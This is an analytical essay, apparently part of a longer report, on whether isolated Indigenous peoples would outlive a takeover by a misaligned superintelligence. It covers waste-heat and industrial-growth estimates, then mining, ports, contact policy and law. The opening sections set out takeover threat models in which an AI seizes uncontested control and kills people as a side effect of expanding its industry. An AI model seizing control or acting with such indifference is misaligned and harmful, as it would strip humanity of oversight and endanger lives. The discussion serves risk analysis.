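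An AI that wanted only its rivals dead could still kill isolated people if it used an indiscriminate weapon. It would not need to find them if it heated the planet or released a disease that reached them. It would choose a more selective method to spare them only if their survival mattered to it or that method was just as easy.

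## Would an AI with no wish to kill them leave them room to live?

An AI that controlled the world and cared nothing for people could kill isolated groups by expanding its industry. Its mines, factories and power stations could take their land or release enough heat to make the tropics unlivable. That much heat would take about three centuries to build up at the average growth rate of the industrial era, but about nine years if industry doubled every year. Leaving people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, so their survival would depend mostly on whether it cared about them even slightly. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is.

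### Death as a side effect

Nickel mining on Halmahera shows on a small scale how a people can lose their room to live. The mining companies want the ore under the forest where the isolated Hongana Manyawa live, and need not bear them any ill will.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* applies similar reasoning to a superintelligence. The website's team accepts the forecasters' point that an AI might never target people in remote places, but argues that the side effects of its other activities would kill them. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic runs into immunity, whereas an industrial economy can keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy in the solar system. The argument has five steps:

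1. A misaligned superintelligence gains control of the world, and nobody can contest it.
2. It can pursue its aims better with more energy, materials and computers, so it keeps expanding its industry.
3. Much of this expansion happens on Earth or uses sunlight that the Earth needs.
4. The expansion continues until forests, reefs and a tolerable climate are gone, and the people who depend on them die.
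5. The AI does not care enough about people to hold back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Spectator describes the book's fictional scenario, in which solar cells darken the sky until crops fail, fusion-powered generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil. No known machine can copy itself like that, but the argument does not depend on one, because ordinary factories could also overheat the planet, though more slowly. According to Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, the two hold that waste heat or industrial by-products alone would make the Earth uninhabitable.

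Another critic, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, objects that the book barely defends its assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. An AI that only answered questions would have no reason to build an industrial empire. But the objection does not answer the side-effect argument, which assumes that an AI with long-term goals has already taken control.

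### How much heat the tropics could bear

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. They use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the sun, so this waste heat hardly affects the climate today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

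Suppose an AI's industry released a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, or 12,000 terawatts. That is 600 times today's energy use, which is a little over nine doublings. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would warm until it radiated 10 percent more:

ΔT = T × ((1 + h)^(1/4) − 1)

Here h is the waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and T is the starting temperature in kelvins. Balbi and Lingam use Earth's average surface temperature, 288 K, which gives 6.9°C of warming. Using the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space, 255 K, gives 6.1°C.

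Both results leave out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and should warm the planet by about 3°C once feedbacks are included. Industry in this example would add about 24 watts per square metre, six times as much, which would cause 18°C of warming at the same ratio. That ratio may not hold for a change this large, but the warming would probably be well above 7°C.

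How soon this could happen depends on the growth rate. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. The supply of workers would then no longer limit production, and the economy could reinvest most of its output instead of consuming about four-fifths of it, as it does now. Binder found that even with no new technology, physical output could double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels.

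| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | Time to reach 600 times today's use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 70 years | 640 years |
| 2 percent a year | 35 years | 320 years |
| 3 percent a year | 23 years | 220 years |
| Binder's estimate without fossil fuels | 2 years | 18 years |
| Binder's main estimate | 1 year | 9 years |

Growth would start more slowly than the last two rows suggest, because few robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. If energy use followed that path and then doubled every one or two years, it would reach 600 times today's level in 13 to 20 years. The oceans would delay part of the warming beyond that.

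Seven degrees of warming would raise the average temperature in the western Amazon to about 32°C, hotter than anywhere rainforest grows today. Manioc tolerates heat well and might still grow, but the game and fish depend on the forest. Balbi and Lingam cite models in which rapid warming of about 6°C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Around North Sentinel the reef would die much earlier, since corals bleach when the sea stays about one degree above its usual summer maximum for several weeks.

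The heat could kill people directly. Balbi and Lingam also cite a 2010 study by Sherwood and Huber, which proposed that 12°C of warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. In that study, some places became too hot and humid for people to survive at about 7°C of warming. Isolated groups live in the humid tropics and have no air conditioning, so few of them would be likely to survive if feedbacks amplified the warming. This would be RAND's heating scenario, except that the AI would not intend to kill anyone.

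### Would the expansion have to happen on Earth?

An AI could reduce the heat by using solar power, because panels capture sunlight that the Earth would mostly have absorbed anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfect panels would add about 30 percent as much heat as nuclear or fossil power, so 12,000 terawatts would warm the planet by about 2°C. But panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, as good ones do now, would have to cover an area larger than all the Earth's land to supply that much power.

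With solar power, isolated peoples would lose their land before the heat became unbearable. Supplying today's 20 terawatts would take roughly half a million square kilometres of solar panels. After five doublings of power use, the panels would cover about 17 million square kilometres, nearly three times the area of the Amazon rainforest. An AI would probably fill the deserts first because they are sunnier, so the forest might survive some of those doublings.

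Industry could also move into space, as the researcher Carl Shulman expects in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He considers waste heat the hardest of the Earth's physical limits to engineer around, while sunlight and minerals are more abundant in space and there is little reason to keep computer chips on the ground. However, much of the pressure to move would come from wanting to keep the Earth habitable. An indifferent AI would not share that aim, and machines can work at temperatures that kill people.

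Companies are already planning to put computing in orbit. *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a 150-kilowatt satellite that would run AI on solar power and radiate its heat into space, though its economics are unproven. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that such computing may arrive by 2027. Matching humanity's current power use would take more than 130 million of these satellites. An AI that preferred space would therefore still have to expand its factories and launch sites on Earth first, though perhaps through far fewer than nine doublings.

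Even if an AI moved into space, the Earth would not be safe indefinitely. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI could surround the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the biosphere. Waste heat from the collectors might keep the Earth from freezing, but it would be infrared radiation, which plants cannot live on. Industry would have to double about 44 times from today's level to use the sun's whole output, which would take 44 years at one doubling a year or about 1,500 years at 2 percent annual growth.

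Soares also argues that an AI with no concern for life would burn the biosphere for fuel, since it could use that energy in addition to the sun's. The gain would be small. A square metre of Amazon rainforest holds roughly 30 kilograms of dry plant matter, and burning it would release about as much energy as the sun delivers there in a month. But even a small gain would be reason enough for a completely indifferent AI to burn the forest.

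### Could it stop partway, or take centuries?

Because the growth is exponential, most of the warming would come in the last few doublings. Not counting feedbacks, the planet would warm by about 1.5°C if an AI stopped after seven doublings, 3°C after eight, and 6°C after nine. An AI that stopped at a hundred times today's energy use might therefore leave the tropics livable, though not necessarily forested.

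In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would be content with so little. He argues that companies train AIs to solve ever harder problems, which rewards persistence, and that if one company built an easygoing AI, that company or a competitor would soon build a more ambitious one. This is a good reason to expect ambitious AIs before a takeover, but a weaker one afterwards, when companies would no longer be choosing which AIs to build.

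Another of his arguments would still apply after a takeover. An AI with a hundred different preferences will have a reason to keep expanding if more energy can always satisfy even one of them a little better. He adds that a lazy AI might build a more energetic one to do its work. Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover argue that even if some AIs did not want rapid growth, it would happen anyway if others did, unless the AIs coordinated or fought to prevent it.

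Growth could also be slower than Binder estimates. A comment published with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, fairly objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. A takeover might also wreck much of the industry that the AI needed. But if 90 percent were lost and industry then doubled every year, replacing it would take only a little over three years.

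If the expansion took three centuries, isolated groups might survive for another dozen generations. One view is that they would be the last to die, much as climate change has driven some species extinct without anyone meaning to harm them. That is plausible if people die from loss of land, since an AI might build on remote forest last, but probably wrong if they die from heat, which would kill people in the Amazon early.

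A long delay before the last people died would not by itself save the species, but it would give the AI more time to lose control or change its aims. It would also complicate the forecasts, because Redwood Research counts an extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. An extinction that took the 320 years of the 2 percent case would not count.

### Why an AI might spare people

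The best reason for hope is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, gave a similar estimate in reply to Soares. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on wildlife, on distant strangers and on gods they don't believe in.

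Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up very little by leaving people room to live, but denies that this settles whether it would do so. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Asking an AI to let that much sunlight reach the Earth, he writes, is like asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would say no, because he has no interest in what the money is for. The comparison is sound for an AI with no concern for people at all, so the dispute is about how likely an AI is to care a little.

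Christiano thinks this is quite likely. He expects AIs to have messy preferences, as people do, and sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might be enough to make an AI care this much. Most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely while giving up almost nothing, and an AI might pick up a similar attitude.

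Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good aims. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference for people. They compare this to conservationists who might edit nature, if they could, to remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI could likewise keep an altered version of humanity that suited it better. This is a strong argument against expecting a good future but a weaker one against expecting survival, because people are still alive in several of their examples, such as a small habitable world where an AI grants people's wishes.

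Nobody has evidence that could settle this, and the published probabilities are guesses. A Redwood Research analysis puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at about 25 percent, including 15 percentage points from industrial expansion. Its author thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A reader who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance that they would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

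An AI's slight concern for people might also fail to save anyone. Christiano worries most about conflict between AIs. An AI without rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but in a war or an industrial race the same delay could lose it most of what it hoped to win. Redwood Research adds that an AI might be impatient, or might never get around to something it cared about so little. Competition already has a similar effect on loggers and miners in the Amazon. A company that left a forest alone would lose the timber to another, so even companies that would prefer to spare it have little reason to.

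People might also bargain for their survival. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI might then prefer a reliable income to attempting a takeover. People would have to make such a bargain before the AI took control, because afterwards they would have little to offer. Yudkowsky notes that trade did not protect Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than anything they might sell. Isolated peoples could not negotiate, so they would depend on outsiders to include their forests in the deal.

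More speculatively, Redwood Research suggests that aliens who cared about humanity could reward an AI for keeping people alive. Soares finds this relatively implausible but doesn't rule it out.

### Saving people without saving the forest

Even an AI that wanted people to survive might not preserve the places where isolated groups live. Redwood Research points out that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in shelters. It could use even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running them as computer programs. Keeping the Earth intact would take the most resources of these options, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI had.

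Moving a people such as the Mashco Piro into a shelter would force contact on them and take away everything they live from. The AI would also have no particular reason to choose them for shelter. If it kept a million city dwellers in shelters and let the forest burn, humanity would survive but the isolated peoples would not.

An AI could easily build around the Yavari-Tapiche corridor, which is home to about 26 groups and covers roughly a thousandth of the world's land. But setting land aside would not be enough, because the corridor's climate depends on the rest of the planet. To keep the corridor livable, the AI would have to limit the heat from its industry everywhere on Earth, or move most of that industry into space.

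### India and the Sentinelese

People who hope for a tolerant superintelligence sometimes point to North Sentinel. India could take the island in a day, and the Sentinelese have killed people who landed there, yet India leaves them alone and keeps others away. If a state can treat a much weaker people this way, perhaps a superintelligence could do the same for humanity.

The comparison with India works well in terms of the resources given up. North Sentinel is about one part in 55,000 of India's land. The sunlight the Earth needs is a share of the sun's output about 40,000 times smaller. Even a small fraction of India's concern for the islanders could therefore be enough for an AI to spare the whole planet.

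But India's restraint comes from a 1956 law, from courts and elected governments that can enforce it, and from citizens who would object if soldiers seized the island, rather than from India's power or how little it gives up by leaving the island alone. Indian officials and citizens are human like the Sentinelese and can imagine being in their place. An AI might learn some of that sympathy from human writing, but it would not inherit it, and once it controlled the world, no court or voter could make it keep a promise.

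The history of the Andamans shows how much depends on the attitude of the stronger side. British officials had a similar advantage over the islanders and used it very differently. In 1880 they carried off an elderly couple and four children from North Sentinel to Port Blair, where the couple soon fell ill and died. The Great Andamanese, who lived where the British wanted to settle, were nearly destroyed.

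India also shows less restraint where land is more valuable. It plans a large port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, where the Shompen live. North Sentinel has no natural harbour and little that anyone wants, so its safety is a poor guide to what even a sympathetic power would do with land it could use. An AI that was still expanding on Earth might see the Amazon as useful land, more like Great Nicobar than North Sentinel.

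## How long will their isolation last, and should it be kept?

Many groups could lose their isolation within a few decades because loggers, miners and settlers keep moving into their land, but nobody has a reliable forecast. Survival International thinks almost half of the groups could be gone within ten years. Anthropologists and campaigners mostly agree that governments should protect the land, but disagree about whether medical teams should approach small groups that are not growing. The chance that these peoples would outlive a global catastrophe is a further reason to protect their land, but it does not justify keeping people isolated if they want contact.

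### The ten-year forecast

Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of isolated groups, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent, according to Survival International. Government projects such as dams, roads and railways threaten at least 38 groups. About three quarters of all groups face several serious dangers at once. The organisation considers the dangers severe enough to destroy more than 90 groups, 48 of them in Brazil, within ten years.

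Survival International's researchers compiled the threats to each group from their own visits, interviews with Indigenous contacts and anthropologists, government records and partner organisations. They left West Papua and parts of the Colombian Amazon out of the totals because insecurity there makes the threats hard to assess. This is a reasonable way to learn which industries operate near which groups, but the organisation does not explain how it derived a period of ten years from these threats. It gives no probabilities and no record of how quickly similar threats destroyed groups in the past. It also writes in one passage that the groups "could" be wiped out and in another that they "will" be if the intrusions continue.

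The forecast is therefore best read as a judgement by well-informed campaigners for these groups, who have a reason to stress the urgency. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he lacked the information to endorse the forecast, although he too thinks the situation has reached a tipping point.

Losing 90 of 196 groups in ten years would mean losing about 6 percent of the remaining groups each year. The number of uncontacted peoples in West Papua may have fallen nearly that fast. Around 2000, outsiders thought 40 or more lived there, and Survival International now estimates two to ten. A fall from 40 to ten in 25 years is about 5 percent a year. But the earlier figure may have been too high, and some of those peoples may have made contact and survived. Earlier predictions of disappearance have also failed. Survival International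 itself points out that some people expected no uncontacted peoples to be left by the twenty-first century.

If the loss continued at 6 percent a year, only about nine of the 196 groups would be left after 50 years. The decline would probably slow, because the most exposed groups would disappear first. Even so, there may be fewer than 196 groups left to survive a catastrophe late in this century.

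### Nickel on Halmahera

According to Mongabay, the main nickel miner on Halmahera is a consortium in which the Chinese company Tsingshan holds 51.3 percent, the French company Eramet 37.8 percent and the Indonesian state company Antam 10 percent. Its mine, Weda Bay Nickel, stood idle for four months in 2026, then reopened with the Indonesian authorities' permission (Karyza, 2026, *Mining operations at Weda Bay Nickel restart after four-month halt*). The halt gave the isolated Hongana Manyawa no lasting protection, since the government could end it with a permit.

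Pressure on the companies has had mixed results. In 2023 Eramet claimed that such populations no longer really existed, even in Amazonia. The German chemical company BASF withdrew from a planned $2.6 billion nickel processing project in 2024, after meetings with Survival International, but the mining continued. Survival International counts the withdrawal as a success. BASF attributed it to changes in the nickel market, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

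Indonesia does not recognise uncontacted peoples, so the Hongana Manyawa cannot rely on a policy of leaving them alone. The social affairs ministry's programme moved many of them out of the forest. In one settlement of a couple of hundred people, 50 to 60 reportedly died within two months. The survivors call that time "the plague". Survival International says the programme is still based on the belief that contact and assimilation are good for everyone, while the government describes its policies as empowerment. If mining drives the remaining families out of the forest, they could face the same diseases with no better preparation.

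### A port on Great Nicobar

India's plans for Great Nicobar are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the central government approved an airport for civilian and military use at Galathea Bay (Bhatnagar, *Great Nicobar Project*). The airport accounts for 130 billion of the project's 810 billion rupees. Officials expect at least one runway to be in use within three years (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Andaman LG Holds Meeting on Great Nicobar Project with MoEFCC*). Work on the port is due to start in 2028 and proceed in three phases (Rajput, 2026, *Galathea Bay Port Construction To Begin In 2028*). The plan also includes a power plant and a new town.

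The government wants the port because Great Nicobar is close to the Malacca Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Indian defence sources quoted in *Great Nicobar Project Boosts India's Maritime Strategy* (2026) say the project includes safeguards for the island's tribal communities. But in February 2024, 39 genocide scholars told the government in a letter that the project would amount to genocide of the Shompen. One of the critics, Mark Levene, argues that people who know what the outcome will be are responsible for it even if they do not intend it.

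Safeguards could keep builders out of part of the forest, but they could do little to preserve the Shompen's isolation from disease. The container port would receive ships from all over the world, and the new town would bring many more people to the island, so the Shompen would lose much of the protection that the sea now gives them. They would also lose some of their pandanus trees, which provide one of their most important foods. A Shompen woman with uncontacted relatives said in 2019 that her people did not want outsiders in their forests.

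India has changed course before. In 1990 it planned to settle the Ang by force, but it later shelved the plan and in 2004 adopted a policy of respecting their self-determination. It also gave up trying to contact the Sentinelese. The government could still move or cancel the port before construction begins, though neither earlier decision required giving up a project of this size.

### Should doctors approach small groups?

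For decades Brazil sent expeditions to contact isolated groups. So many people died that the government's own field agents pressed for a different approach, and in the late 1980s FUNAI adopted a no-contact policy. Under such a policy, a government protects an isolated group's land, monitors it from a distance and does not approach the people. Brazil makes exceptions in emergencies, as when it tried to contact a small band of Kawahiva and the man called Tanaru.

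The policy depends on who runs it. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, the government put an evangelical pastor in charge of the unit for uncontacted peoples, which gave the pastor access to the groups' coordinates. Fiona Watson of Survival International described this in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025). Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has increased budgets and patrols.

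In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged the no-contact policy in *Science*. They proposed controlled contact, a planned approach by a team with medical care, and wrote that remaining hidden was "not viable in the long term" (quoted in Stabroek News, *Brazilian government rejects calls for forced contact with isolated Amazonian tribes*, 2016). Walker and colleagues developed the case in 2016, arguing that most isolated groups are tiny and not growing, and that violence and disease already reach them with no doctors there to treat them. They argued that deaths after contact have become less common and that a good team could reduce them further. They also believe that people stay isolated mainly out of fear, and that governments can more easily protect a people's rights once they know the people.

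Their advice depends on whether the group is growing and whether the government can organise the contact well:

| | Group is growing | Group is not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-organised contact is possible | Maintain isolation and monitor remotely | Make contact |
| Well-organised contact is not possible | Maintain isolation and monitor remotely | Improve protection and plan for contact |

A well-organised team would include doctors and translators, often from neighbouring peoples. It would bring food, antibiotics, antiviral drugs and vaccines, keep sick people apart from the others, and stay for a long time. The government would also have to secure the group's land immediately.

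Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru rejected the proposal as dangerous and illegal in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*, and said that isolated peoples have the right to decide about contact themselves. They argued that the real threats are violence, invasion and racism, and that calling these peoples unviable helps those who want their land. Time reported that FUNAI also rejected it in 2016, in an open letter with 18 signatories that warned of the lethal risks of contact.

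The organisations described the proposal as forced contact, which is not quite fair to the 2016 paper. It recommends protecting the land instead if people refuse peaceful contact. But a team has to approach people to learn that they refuse, and one visit can be enough to infect them. Not all Indigenous people oppose contact. Walker and colleagues say the Acre group's contacted neighbours favour it, partly because they fear raids.

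Survival International adds in *A Dangerous Controversy* that the contacts Walker and Hill chose as examples were catastrophic, and that outsiders' attempts at contact are always fatal. "Always" is too strong, since none of the 35 Aché at Puerto Barra died of a contact-related disease. The organisation's better point is that medical care has to last. People have died when carers left, so a government would have to keep paying for doctors long after the public had lost interest.

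### When would contact save lives?

If a group of 40 people lost 10 percent of its members in an epidemic after contact, as the 2015 mortality model predicts, four people would die. Leaving the group alone would lead to more deaths on average only if its chance of dying out over the same period were above 10 percent. If medical care failed and the group lost 43 percent of its members, the average population decline after contact in Brazil, that chance would have to be above 43 percent. This comparison leaves out deaths in a group that shrinks but survives, as well as what the people themselves want.

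By this arithmetic, if more than 90 groups really will disappear within ten years, as Survival International's most pessimistic wording has it, even badly managed contact might save lives. That would support Walker and Hill's position. Survival International does not draw that conclusion because it proposes removing the intruders instead. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether governments can and will do that. A government that cannot keep miners out of a forest is also unlikely to keep doctors there for years, so controlled contact would often fail in the same places as land protection.

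The case for controlled contact is strongest for a group that has safe land and a government able to provide lasting care, but too few young adults left to continue. If the group wanted to join relatives or neighbours, contact might provide marriage partners, which better protection of the forest cannot do.

The growth of the Acre group is evidence for leaving people alone. Walker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it provided "tentative empirical support" for no-contact policies. José Carlos Meirelles, a Brazilian protection officer, said in 2010 that 20 years of monitoring showed that protecting people without contacting them worked. His evidence is not fully independent of theirs, because he spent much of his career in Acre.

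The 2016 proposal already recommended leaving growing groups isolated, so one thriving group does not refute it. Walker and colleagues still doubt that most small, unconnected groups can last. The isolated Yanomami are a bigger problem for the proposal. In 2016 Walker and colleagues called them a worst case and thought they might already be extinct, but the group had only moved. A government that acted on the 2016 assessment might have risked contact with people who were doing better than they appeared in satellite images.

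Satellites cannot show whether people are ill or why a garden has stopped growing. Until outsiders have a better way to tell a small, stable group from a dying one, the safer course is to protect the land and keep a medical team ready in case people come out. The team would need much the same doctors, vaccines and translators that Walker and Hill want, but the isolated people would decide when to meet them.

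### What the law requires

International law recognises Indigenous peoples' right to own their land collectively and their right to self-determination, which includes the right to refuse contact. The main texts are Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Outsiders who want to mine, log or build on Indigenous land must obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent.

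Nobody can safely ask an isolated people for that consent. Subhra Bhattacharjee, who heads the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, told Grattan that the land should be a no-go zone without consent. Survival International also concludes that the law prohibits all outside activity there. The reasoning is sound, because otherwise a company would face fewer restrictions on the land of people who avoid it than on the land of people it can consult.

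These rights are much harder to enforce in some countries than in others. The seven South American countries with isolated groups have ratified Convention 169, but India and Indonesia have not, and the UN Declaration is not a binding treaty. But ratification does not guarantee protection. In 2025 Peru's Congress rejected a reserve at Yavari-Mirim, in the corridor with more isolated groups than anywhere else.

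The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied these principles to the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live in and around Ecuador's Yasuní National Park. In a judgment published in March 2025, its first about peoples in voluntary isolation, the court ruled that Ecuador had failed to protect them. Among other measures, it ordered Ecuador to carry out the result of a 2023 referendum, in which voters chose to end oil drilling in part of the park.

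Ecuador had closed a first well in 2024 and said it would need about five years to close the rest. It is unclear how far the government has complied since the judgment. Such rulings are binding, but the court has no police or budget to enforce them, so the Tagaeri and Taromenane depend on the same government that failed to protect them to carry out the ruling.

### Would it be wrong to value them as insurance?

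A government would not wrong isolated peoples by protecting their forest in the hope that they might one day save humanity from extinction. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat people merely as a means to an end. This allows a patient to use a doctor to get well, because the doctor has agreed and the patient respects the doctor's other interests. Isolated peoples have not agreed to anything, but a government that keeps miners out is doing what they appear to want and asks nothing of them in return.

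If a policy protected isolated peoples only as insurance against human extinction, it would offer no reason to defend the land of the last three Akuntsu, who could not repopulate the Earth, or Tanaru's forest while he was alive. A policy based on rights protects three people as firmly as 500. One test of a government's motives is whether it would still keep loggers out if scientists proved that the group could never save the species.

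Hanson's idea of stocking a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers goes much further than leaving people where they are. He imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, where the occupants would need the discipline to wait peacefully until it was safe to come out. He suggests keeping their skills fresh by rotating them in from a well-protected region where they practised "simple lifestyles". He also suggests testing refuges by isolating people near them for long periods.

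Hanson does not say that these people should come from uncontacted groups or be forced to take part. Volunteers who understood the plan could agree to it, as submarine crews do. Uncontacted people could not agree without first being contacted, and moving them would expose them to disease and take them from their land. Even with volunteers, the organisers would have a reason to discourage the residents' children from choosing another life, because the plan works only if people in the protected region keep living by hunting or simple farming.

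Beckstead's argument against bunkers places no direct burden on isolated peoples. But if governments spent less on shelters because of it, they would be relying on people who never agreed to that role and who might no longer be isolated when a catastrophe came. Governments that want insurance against a catastrophe should pay for their own shelters and food stores, and treat the survival of isolated peoples as a matter of rights.

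### If a group wants contact

For most groups today, the insurance argument and the rights argument both support keeping intruders out, setting up buffer zones and making sure nobody carries an infection into the forest. The two arguments conflict when isolated people decide they want to meet outsiders.

Isolated people sometimes make contact themselves. In 1984 nine Pintupi people in Australia made contact with other Pintupi, and some Cinta Larga in Brazil approached outsiders in the 1960s. Under the rights argument, a government should help such people with medical care and secure land, whereas someone who valued them only as insurance against a global catastrophe would want to send them back into isolation.

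Unless rights limit the calculation, counting expected lives could justify keeping a people isolated against their will for the benefit of strangers who may never exist. Suppose a village of 65 people had a one-in-a-million chance of saving the species, and 100 billion people would live in the future if it did. The expected gain would be 100,000 lives, far more than the village's population. These figures are invented, but almost any small chance gives a similar result if the future is large enough.

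The practical loss would be smaller than the calculated one. People who make contact still know how to garden and hunt, and if they keep their land, they may be able to feed themselves after a collapse. They would also gain vaccines, possible marriage partners and, over time, some immunity, although a new pandemic could reach them more easily. Helping a group through a contact it has chosen could therefore preserve much of its value as a refuge.

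It is harder to know whether a group has really chosen contact. Survival International argues that people who come out because others have destroyed their hunting grounds have been forced, just as if someone had threatened them with a gun. The Awá who took yams at Tawari in November 2026 may have been in that position. In such a case, the government owes them food and medical care at once, and it should also restore the land so that they can go back if they wish.

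Outsiders can also misread signals from isolated peoples. In Ecuador, an American missionary, Karen Duffy, reportedly interpreted spears left by the Taromenane as thanks for her gifts. Penti Baihua, a Waorani man whose people are closely related to the Taromenane, told Survival International in 2025 that his people never left spears as an invitation when they lived without contact. He said they had other ways to show friendship, but refused to describe them in case the missionary used them.
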